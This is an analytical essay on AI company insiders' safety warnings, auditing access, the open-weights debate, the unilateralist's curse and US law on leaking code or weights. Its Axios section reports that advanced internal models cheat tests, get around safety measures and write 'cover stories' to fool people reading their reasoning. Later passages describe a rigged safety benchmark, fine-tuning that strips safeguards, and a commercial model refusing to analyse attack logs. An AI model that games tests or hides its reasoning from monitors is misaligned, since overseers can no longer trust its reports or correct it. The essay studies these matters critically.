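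The OpenAI employee who quit did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but he thought they needed to get much closer to perfection the first time. LampLighter's web forum post *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reposts a longer extract, in which he compares AI companies with nuclear power plants, whose operators plan slowly and add layers of backup so that one human error does not cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies do not know how to work this way, "but other people do".

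OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This does not answer Robinson's objection that some failures may be too large to learn from afterwards. He had already accepted that the company improves its safeguards after each failure.

Some readers were more interested in his money. 凤凰网 quotes one who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know, but wealth makes it easier to leave, and a wealthy person's warning may still be right.

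### The unnamed employees

On November 24, Axios published the broadest warning of the year, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

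Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and the sources said that more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people watching them. If so, one of the main methods for detecting this cheating is becoming less reliable.

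Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that the internal models are hard to control.

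### Whether outsiders can check a warning without documents

None of the three warnings in autumn 2026 came with published internal documents, so critics can fairly object that readers have no way to tell whether the fears are well founded. 凤凰网's commentary on Robinson makes a similar complaint, calling for real evidence that AI must slow down after so many worried resignation letters.

How far the objection succeeds depends on the claim, as a comparison of the cases makes clear.

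| Case | What an outsider could check | What an outsider had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo, 2024** | The terms of the exit agreements, in documents that Vox published | His judgement that OpenAI would not act responsibly with more advanced AI |
| **Right to Warn, 2024** | The identities of seven signatories, and the gaps in whistleblower law | What the signatories had seen at work |
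| **Coxon, 2026** | Public agreement from Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Amodei | What executives said in private, and how the race affected their decisions |
| **Robinson, 2026** | OpenAI's launch reports, its stated method of deployment and the Hugging Face attack | How staff balanced speed and care from day to day |
| **Mills's sources, 2026** | The existence of powerful unreleased models, and the companies' replies | The test results, and how many employees shared the fear |

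Kokotajlo's case is the easiest to check, and it did involve confidential documents. But they exposed a contract, and a rival could not have used them to build a better model. They also let readers compare Altman's statement that he had not known about the provision with papers that carried his signature. So an insider can sometimes publish documents without revealing any technical secrets. Kokotajlo's wider fear about OpenAI's future conduct was a prediction, which no document could have proved.

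Robinson's argument also holds up fairly well against the objection, because much of it concerns public events. A reader can look at what OpenAI released and what went wrong, then decide whether the nuclear comparison is apt. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint could also be checked. Lawfare quotes him as saying that his safety team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. An investigator could compare that promise with OpenAI's records without learning how any model worked.

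In Coxon's case, outsiders could confirm that senior people at Anthropic really were afraid. This was useful to know because companies have an interest in sounding calm, and some sceptics had dismissed such talk as marketing. But agreement among four colleagues is only evidence of what they believe, not a measurement of the danger, and Hubinger called his figure of more than 10% a personal view.

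The objection weakens the claims in Mills's article most. More than two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than one, but some may have been repeating the same internal discussions, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of a company or most of it. Outsiders know that strong unreleased models exist, because Anthropic and OpenAI have announced mathematical proofs by them, but they cannot tell from the article which model wrote cover stories, how often it did so or under what conditions. A regulator would need those details to decide whether to act.

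An insider could tell a regulator or an outside evaluator the date of a test, the name of the model and the decision that managers took afterwards, without handing over a document. The recipient would then know what to ask the company for. The people who told the *Financial Times* about OpenAI's shortened safety tests made this kind of claim, which an investigator could check against the company's records. Coxon's remark that executives are privately afraid gives an investigator much less to look for.

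Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of this checking. He wants them to have access much like an employee's, so they can verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A worried researcher could point an evaluator to a test, and the evaluator could examine it without any secret leaving the company. But Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is voluntary, and an evaluator who depends on a company's permission is in a weaker position than a bank supervisor with legal powers.

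Deutscher quotes Azeem Azhar, who wrote that if Anthropic were honest, the risk of extinction would appear in its IPO filing. A company can face legal claims for misleading investors in such a filing, so statements there carry more weight than a post on social media. But companies list many remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a sentence about extinction would not reveal what happened when the company tested a particular model.

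Some claims cannot be confirmed from records alone. To find out whether a model hides its reasoning, for example, someone independent has to run it, and at present the company decides who can do that. If the company refuses access, even a precise and truthful warning can go unconfirmed, which is one reason some people think an insider might be justified in publishing the model itself.

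## The case for publishing the code or weights, and the case against

When a company refuses to let outsiders test a model, an insider could settle the dispute by publishing it. The best arguments for doing so come from AI audit researchers and from companies that support open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of these researchers and companies were defending something narrower, such as secure access for auditors or a company's freedom to release its own model.

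### Independent tests need the real system

Outside investigations of closed models can be very limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. If an employee had contradicted OpenAI about how that model behaved, the researchers could not have run it to find out who was right.

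Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model cannot try every question, so good answers do not prove that a fault is absent. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors with "white-box" access can examine the weights and the model's internal calculations, and can fine-tune the model to see whether dangerous abilities come back.

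Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's internal calculations helps auditors. In one experiment they trained 1,500 small models and simulated a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. They scored auditing programs on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only the final answers scored about 0.5, however much data and computing power it had. Scores rose as the programs were given more of the models' internal calculations.

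Another experiment tested programs for detecting lies by large language models. With 3,000 examples but no access to the models' internal layers, the programs scored 0.90 on average. Access to one layer raised the average to 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But even programs with full access scored only 0.67 on average, instead of 0.99, on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

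These results are a good reason to let auditors look inside a model, but a weaker reason to publish it, because auditors can have that access without everyone else having a copy. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, but they also set out ways to keep the weights on the developer's servers, and they do not defend unauthorised release.

### Some wrongdoing is visible only in code

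A company might give its model a hidden instruction to favour the company's products, or write code that recognises questions from a standard benchmark test and handles them differently. Users would struggle to prove either from the model's answers, but a programmer with the harness code might find it in an afternoon.

Anthropic accidentally exposed the code of its Claude Code harness in March 2026, and the developer alex000kim published an analysis, *The Claude Code Source Leak*, the same day. The code included an "undercover mode" that Anthropic had not previously disclosed, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The security company Trend Micro describes this mode as a module that stops the agent from accidentally revealing internal information, such as the codenames of models, although the name suggests deception. People who read a system's code can therefore find a hidden instruction and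 still disagree about whether it was wrong.

A hidden objective that a model acquires in training is harder to find because no line of code contains it. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered such an objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This is the best technical argument for releasing weights. But the successful team also had the training data, which outsiders would lack if an employee published only the weights.

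### The open-weights letters of July 2026

Secrecy also leaves a few companies in control of an important technology. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter led by Microsoft, made this argument in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories. The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories did not want the US government to restrict such models.

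They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If the weights are open, many more researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The AI researcher Andrew Ng agreed, writing in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that openness "casts sunlight on technology". He pointed out that when Hugging Face asked a commercial model to analyse the logs of an attack on the company, the model refused on safety grounds, so Hugging Face ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers instead. The incident is a good argument for making capable open models available, but Hugging Face did not need a leaked closed model.

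Ng and the signatories were defending authorised release. OpenAI and Google signed the letter while keeping their best models closed. The signatories accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns". They were thinking of competitors rather than whistleblowers, but they offered no support to an employee who publishes a model against the company's wishes.

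Dario Amodei replied three days later for Anthropic, which had not signed. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights can strengthen competition, but doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He feared, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to put in place. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

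The Next Web reports that some critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Anthropic does earn its money from closed models, but Nvidia and Amazon, which signed the letter, can profit from selling chips or computing power to people who run open models.

The two sides disagreed about what a company should be free to do with its own model. A company that plans a release can test how easily people could misuse the model, filter its training data and give access in stages. An employee acting alone who uploads the weights would probably skip these steps, including the tests Amodei wants.

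In 1979, staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, went further than the signatories. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the staff worked out how the hydrogen bomb works and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and thought that ending this was worth the risk of helping more countries to build the bomb. Someone who published a dangerous model to break the power of AI companies would be making much the same trade-off.

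### Safeguards rarely survive publication

The main drawback of publishing a model's weights is that nobody can take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

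People who download a model can leave out any filters that run alongside it. Safeguards inside the model are also fragile. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have needed as few as ten unrelated fine-tuning examples to defeat some of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Some models can withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the August version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that an attack on that scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

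*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model over ten times more resistant than standard methods did to learning dangerous biological capabilities later. A company that never intends to publish its weights has less reason to filter its training data, since it can monitor its users instead. Its model could therefore be more dangerous after a leak than a similar model designed for open release. Attackers may also be able to use a leaked copy to find weaknesses in similar closed models, a risk that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

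*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) partly answers the objection that people can strip the safeguards from open models. Researchers did the same to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. But a company can close a fine-tuning service that people abuse.

A defender of leaking could also argue that the extra danger is short-lived, because the best open models trail the closed ones by only several months. But a few months could matter a lot to people fixing security flaws. And if the gap is that short, safety researchers will soon have a comparable model to study legally, so only someone who wants to expose a particular company's conduct needs that company's model.

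### Information hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers publishing a warning about a model as well as publishing its weights, and Bostrom's categories help to tell the two apart.

Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the weights of a dangerous model, create a "data hazard". A general idea can be enough to create an "idea hazard". For instance, if an insider revealed that a model had found a new way to attack power grids, capable people might start looking for it. An "attention hazard" arises when someone draws attention to a danger that is already public knowledge.

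An insider's general warning can create a hazard even if it reveals no trade secrets. But a criminal who hears the warning still has to do most of the work himself, whereas one who has the weights might be able to use the model for much of it.

Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its costs. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. His list of information hazards includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a competitor will learn a company's secrets. Losing those secrets harms the company but not necessarily anyone else, so an insider should not mistake it for a danger to the public.

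In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good for both present and future generations. He was more worried about making source code open, which could intensify competition between developers.

### The unilateralist's curse

An insider can weigh all these hazards carefully and still make the wrong decision. The more people who can publish a model, the more likely one of them will wrongly decide to do so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

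Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that 20 insiders could publish it. All of them want what is best for everyone. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication beneficial, and so a 95% chance of leaving the model alone. If they judge independently, the chance that all 20 leave it alone is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

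1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With 100 insiders, it would be more than 99%. The most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the others cannot undo the decision. To bring the risk for 20 people back down to 5%, each would have to cut their chance of error to about 0.26%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, take a vote or defer to an institution such as the law. Someone who cannot consult the others should consider what it would imply if no one else were in favour. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

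### Testing the assumptions

Colleagues at an AI company do not judge independently, because they read the same reports and discuss them. Suppose the 20 insiders belong to four teams of five, and each team always reaches a shared view. There are then four independent judgements, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. If all 20 always think alike, the risk is 5%.

But people who think alike are bad at correcting each other. If the 20 judged independently, the chance of a majority wrongly favouring publication would be less than one in a billion. If they always agreed, a vote would be wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single person. An insider should therefore be cautious about treating the agreement of close colleagues as confirmation.

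The insiders will not have equal information either. Suppose ten of them know the model well and have a 1% chance of error, while the other ten know less and have a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, and the risk that at least one of them errs barely changes, rising to about 65%. Unequal information matters more if the person who disagrees knows something the others do not. An engineer who alone has seen a falsified test result may be right to think that the public should know. Her colleagues might agree if they saw it too, so their silence is very weak evidence that she is wrong.

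In the model, everyone acts for the common good, but employees may stay silent to protect their jobs or equity. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this point about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Many of the people who chose not to leak the papers had taken part in what they revealed. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a vote among people with access would probably have stopped Ellsberg, and suggest that an imaginary vote could include outsiders.

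The post argues that acting alone has mostly been good for the world, because fear, loyalty and punishment already hold people back. That description fits AI companies, where staff have risked millions of dollars by speaking out. But Ellsberg published a history, which readers could not use as a weapon, so his example supports disclosing documents much more than disclosing weights.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, replied that institutions often keep the curse under control. If a researcher is too optimistic about a new drug, for example, later trials will probably catch the mistake. He thought the curse was most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three. If an insider published a dangerous model, no later trial would catch the mistake.

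The curse justifies a high bar for publishing weights but a low one for reporting to a regulator in confidence. The same arithmetic gives a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 insiders will send a regulator a mistaken report. But such a report only takes up some of the regulator's time and causes the company some trouble, and the regulator can correct the mistake. A regulator who receives several reports can also compare them with each other and with the company's records. Reporting therefore brings together information that the insiders hold separately, which is the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest.

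The unilateralist's curse also counts against giving managers a veto over reports. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises when any one person can block something useful. If a justified warning needs the approval of five managers, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 23% chance that at least one will stop it. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), recommends building institutions that make these situations rarer. A regulator that insiders trust would be a good example.

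Employees can also act together in public without publishing a model. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

### Ranking five disclosures about a rigged test

Suppose a company announces that its new model refused 98% of harmful requests on a well-known safety test. An engineer discovers that the harness detects the test's questions and adds an instruction to refuse them. Without the instruction, the model refuses only 60%. She could expose this in several ways. The table ranks them roughly from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

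| Disclosure | Proof gained | Danger released | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary of what happened** | 1 | 1 | Rests on her word, but tells an investigator what to ask for |
| **Evaluation log** | 3 | 4 | Shows both scores but not the cause; may contain harmful answers unless she removes them |
| **Code excerpt** | 4 | 2 | Shows how the company rigged the test, but cannot run the model |
| **Supervised access for an evaluator** | 5 | 3 | Lets the evaluator run the model with and without the instruction; the evaluator could leak details |
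| **Full weights** | 2 | 5 | Let anyone measure the 60%, but do not contain the rigged harness |

Publishing the weights is a poor choice here because it would create the most danger and provide less proof than publishing a few lines of code. The company could also say that the leaked copy was a different version from the one it tested.

The ranking would change if the wrongdoing were a hidden objective the model acquired in training. A code excerpt might prove nothing in that case, and the weights would be much more valuable. Supervised access would still be at least as good as publication, because an evaluator could examine the weights, training data and harness together.

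*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that stronger proof tends to bring more danger, because the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. Less sensitive material, however, may prove too little. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), auditors with restricted access may learn what a company's policies are meant to do without learning whether they work.

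Supervised access can let auditors examine the evidence with less danger than publishing the code or weights. Casper and colleagues describe software that would let auditors run their own analyses without copying the weights, and secure rooms at the company where they could work. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors also see incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions, with secure channels and legal safeguards to protect this material.

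The engineer cannot arrange such access herself, because only the company, or an authority that can compel the company, can grant it. Her best first step is therefore to give a regulator the summary in confidence and offer the log or code excerpt if the law allows it.

The hardest case is one in which the company refuses access, no authority will act and an insider can prove the danger only with the weights. But if the danger is that the model can help kill large numbers of people, publishing the weights would give that help to anyone who wanted it, so stronger proof of the danger is also a stronger reason not to publish them.

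Publication is easier to defend when a model is unfair rather than dangerous, such as one that rejects job applicants because of their race. Even then, outsiders may not need the weights to measure the unfairness. Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditors could measure unequal treatment of two groups and found that extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. An employee who published the weights could also face criminal charges or a lawsuit, even if the model wasn't dangerous.

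## When sharing proprietary code or weights is unlawful

An employee in the United States who gives away a company's code or weights can break several laws at once. The company can sue for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets and copyright infringement, and prosecutors can bring charges under laws on trade secrets, computer access and exports. Good motives help against only some of these claims.

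### Contracts and civil trade secret claims

Breach of contract is often the easiest claim to prove. The company must show that it had a valid agreement with the employee and that the employee disclosed something the agreement forbids. If it wants damages, it must also show a loss. The information does not have to be a trade secret, and the employee's reasons usually don't matter. A court can order the employee to pay or to return files, but breach of contract alone does not carry a prison sentence.

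Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reported to the authorities, but someone who goes to a newspaper has a weaker case. *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes how Joshua Callington, an auditor at the company UL, took more than 76,000 documents and gave some to The New York Times for an article about auditors who failed to detect migrant child labour. UL dismissed him and sued. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, but she held that laws protecting reports to government did not shield him from liability for giving confidential information to the press. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not settle what he owed.

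Civil trade secret claims rest on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws. A company must show that it took reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret, and that the defendant obtained the information improperly or disclosed it in breach of a duty. It does not have to show that the defendant wanted to profit. A company whose employee posted a frontier model's weights could almost certainly meet this test.

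The court can order the defendant to stop and award the owner's losses along with any gains the defendant made. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary cases, a judge can have copies seized without warning the person who holds them. Because a frontier model costs so much to train, the damages for leaking one could far exceed what an engineer could pay.

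Evidence of misconduct is harder for the company to claim as a trade secret, because the federal definition covers only information that other people could profit from knowing. An insider could argue that a bad safety result is confidential but not a trade secret, because a rival could not use it. That argument would not help her against the contract claim.

### The Economic Espionage Act

Prosecutors have to prove more about what the defendant intended. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, applies to a person who knowingly takes, copies, sends or receives a secret, intending to convert it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. The person must also intend or know that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count.

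Section 1831, which covers economic espionage, applies when the person intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agents. It carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

Section 1832 once covered only secrets in products made for commerce. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs's trading software, partly because the bank used the software itself and never meant to sell it. Congress amended the section the same year to include products and services "used in or intended for use in" commerce. The section therefore probably now covers the theft of a model that a company keeps for internal use.

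An insider who published weights as a warning would have a reasonable defence under section 1832, because she might not intend anyone to profit. On the section's wording, prosecutors would have to show that she intended the economic benefit, not just that she knew competitors would use the model. Knowledge is enough only for the injury to the owner. Section 1831 is more dangerous for her in this respect, because knowing that a foreign government will benefit is enough, and the benefit need not be economic. She would have reason to expect that a foreign intelligence service might download a powerful model from a public website. No court is known to have applied either section to such a release.

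### Three cases of alleged theft for gain

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large models. While still working at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train its own large models.

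In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts under each section. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Law, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The jury could still convict him of theft, because copying a secret with the required intent is already a crime.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

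On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, far below the maximum, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a $2,500 fine in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

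xAI's case against its former engineer Xuechen Li is at a much earlier stage. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) lists breach of his confidentiality agreement as its first claim. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that Li confessed in a handwritten note. The court issued a temporary restraining order on September 2, 2025. Li's lawyer accepted that an order would come but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Press coverage of the dispute reports no final judgment against him.

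xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again on June 15, the second time without permission to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) gives her reasoning: asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything. She was ruling on OpenAI's conduct, so the dismissal does not clear Li.

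Neither Ding nor Li is known to have warned anyone about a danger, and Ding had a company that could have used the files he secretly copied. These differences from whistleblowing could decide a prosecution under section 1832, but they matter much less in a civil case, because xAI could have brought the same contract claim against an engineer who sent its code to a safety researcher.

### Copyright and takedown notices

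Copyright protects source code as soon as a person writes it. To win a civil case, a company must show that it owns the copyright and that the defendant copied or distributed the code without permission. If it registered the work in time, it can claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving a loss. Wilful infringement can also be a crime. One provision sets a maximum of three years in prison for people who post a program online before its commercial release, even if they make no money. It may not apply if the company sells access to the program on its own servers and never plans to distribute copies.

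American courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and in 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington relied on that rule to refuse copyright in a picture that a machine had made on its own. No person chooses any of the billions of numbers in a model's weights. A company could argue, however, that its engineers shaped those numbers through creative choices about the training data and the model's design. The same question arises for code that an AI model wrote with little human involvement.

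Whether copyright protects weights affects how quickly a company can get copies taken down. A copyright owner can send a notice to a website that hosts infringing material, and a host that removes the material promptly avoids liability for what its users posted. Hosts therefore tend to comply, and Anthropic sent such notices after the Claude Code exposure. A company cannot base such a notice on a trade secret, so if weights have no copyright, it would need a court order to force a host to remove them, though many hosts would probably do so without one.

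The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the host can then restore it after ten business days unless the owner sues. The poster can also argue fair use, which allows some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. In 2003 students posted internal e-mails from Diebold, a maker of voting machines, that discussed flaws in its products, and Diebold sent takedown notices. A federal judge in California ruled that publishing some of the e-mails was plainly fair use and that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and the company paid $125,000.

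Someone who published a few lines of code that prove misconduct would have a similar fair use defence. Their defence would be much weaker if they published a whole model, because people could use the copy in place of the company's product. Fair use is not a defence to a trade secret or contract claim.

### Computer access after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who was allowed to use a licence plate database only for police work, but searched it in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken this law, because people exceed their access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, whatever their reason for using the ones they may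 enter.

An engineer whose job gives her access to a model's weights therefore does not commit this offence by copying them for a forbidden purpose. She might commit it if she borrowed a colleague's password, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve access, or logged in after the company dismissed her. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the information is worth more than $5,000, as a frontier model's weights would be.

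The Supreme Court left open whether a company can put files off limits with a written policy alone or has to use a technical barrier. It is therefore unclear whether an employee breaks the law by opening an unlocked folder that a policy reserves for another team.

State law can be stricter. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states held that California's computer crime law covers people who have valid access but knowingly take or copy data without permission. Many frontier developers are based in California, so *Van Buren* protects their staff less than it first appears. The California law exempts acts within the scope of an employee's job, but a company would argue that copying files for outsiders falls outside that scope.

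### Export controls

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods, and sending a file abroad can count as an export. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The government can also impose civil penalties without proving that the person meant to break the law. These can be more than $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater.

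In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Other controls can still apply, for example when an exporter knows that the recipient will use a model for weapons or military intelligence. The department can also tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item without publishing a general rule. An insider in late 2026 therefore cannot assume that the 2025 rule's failure leaves her free to send a model abroad. The controls on technology for making advanced chips are older and more settled, and a large set of internal files might include some of that technology.

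Export rules generally exempt information that is already public. The 2025 rule likewise exempted weights that anyone could download. It is unclear whether an insider could rely on this exemption if her own unauthorised upload made the weights public.

### The whistleblower immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 includes an immunity for whistleblowers. Under section 1833(b), individuals are not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers secrets in court filings made under seal, which the public cannot read.

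Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. The older exception covered only reports to a government body with authority over the violation, and the 2016 version drops that condition. The U.S. Code requires employers to mention the immunity in any new contract that governs confidential information. An employer cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from an employee who did not receive this notice.

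The immunity has large gaps for AI insiders. It applies only to suspected violations of law, so it does not clearly protect an engineer who reports a dangerous but legal model. It does not mention journalists, outside evaluators or foreign regulators. By its terms it protects people from trade secret law, so they would need other defences against contract and copyright claims, and it expressly does not protect unlawful access to the material. Katyal sees whistleblower protection as a way to counterbalance the secrecy of proprietary algorithms, but an immunity this narrow can only partly do that.

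Courts have also been slow to apply it. Timothy Hillman, a federal judge in Massachusetts, issued the first reported decision in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016). Lawyers for Unum, an insurer, had interviewed Timothy Loftus, one of its directors, in an internal investigation. Over the following days, security cameras recorded him leaving with boxes and shopping bags of documents. When Unum sued, Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying he had given the documents to his attorney to investigate unlawful conduct.

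The judge refused because he had to accept Unum's account at that stage, and it did not show which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to the attorney or whether he had other plans for them. Loftus had also not filed a whistleblower suit. The judge ordered him to deliver the documents to the court and destroy all copies. He based that order on Unum's claim for conversion (wrongful control of someone else's property), so he did not have to decide whether the trade secret claims would succeed.

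CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) argues that this defeated the immunity's purpose of sparing whistleblowers the cost and strain of defending a trade secret lawsuit. That criticism is persuasive because an employer will rarely describe its former employee as a whistleblower in its complaint, so an employee who has to rely on that complaint will usually lose the early motion. Foley's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have done better if he had first filed an answer setting out his own facts.

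A former manager won the first dismissal under the immunity in 2018, in *Christian*. But she had disclosed the documents under a court order, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, so her purpose was much easier to establish than that of someone who takes files from the office. In a later case, an employee named Young had given his attorney documents from his employer, Argos, and the attorney had filed a whistleblower suit. The court still declined to dismiss Argos's trade secret claim early because Argos alleged that much of what Young took was unrelated to that suit, according to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update*.

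In 2019, the law firm Troutman reviewed the few decisions on the immunity and concluded that people who rely on it usually have to prove each of its parts through discovery, when both sides exchange evidence. So an insider who is immune may still spend a long time in court proving it.

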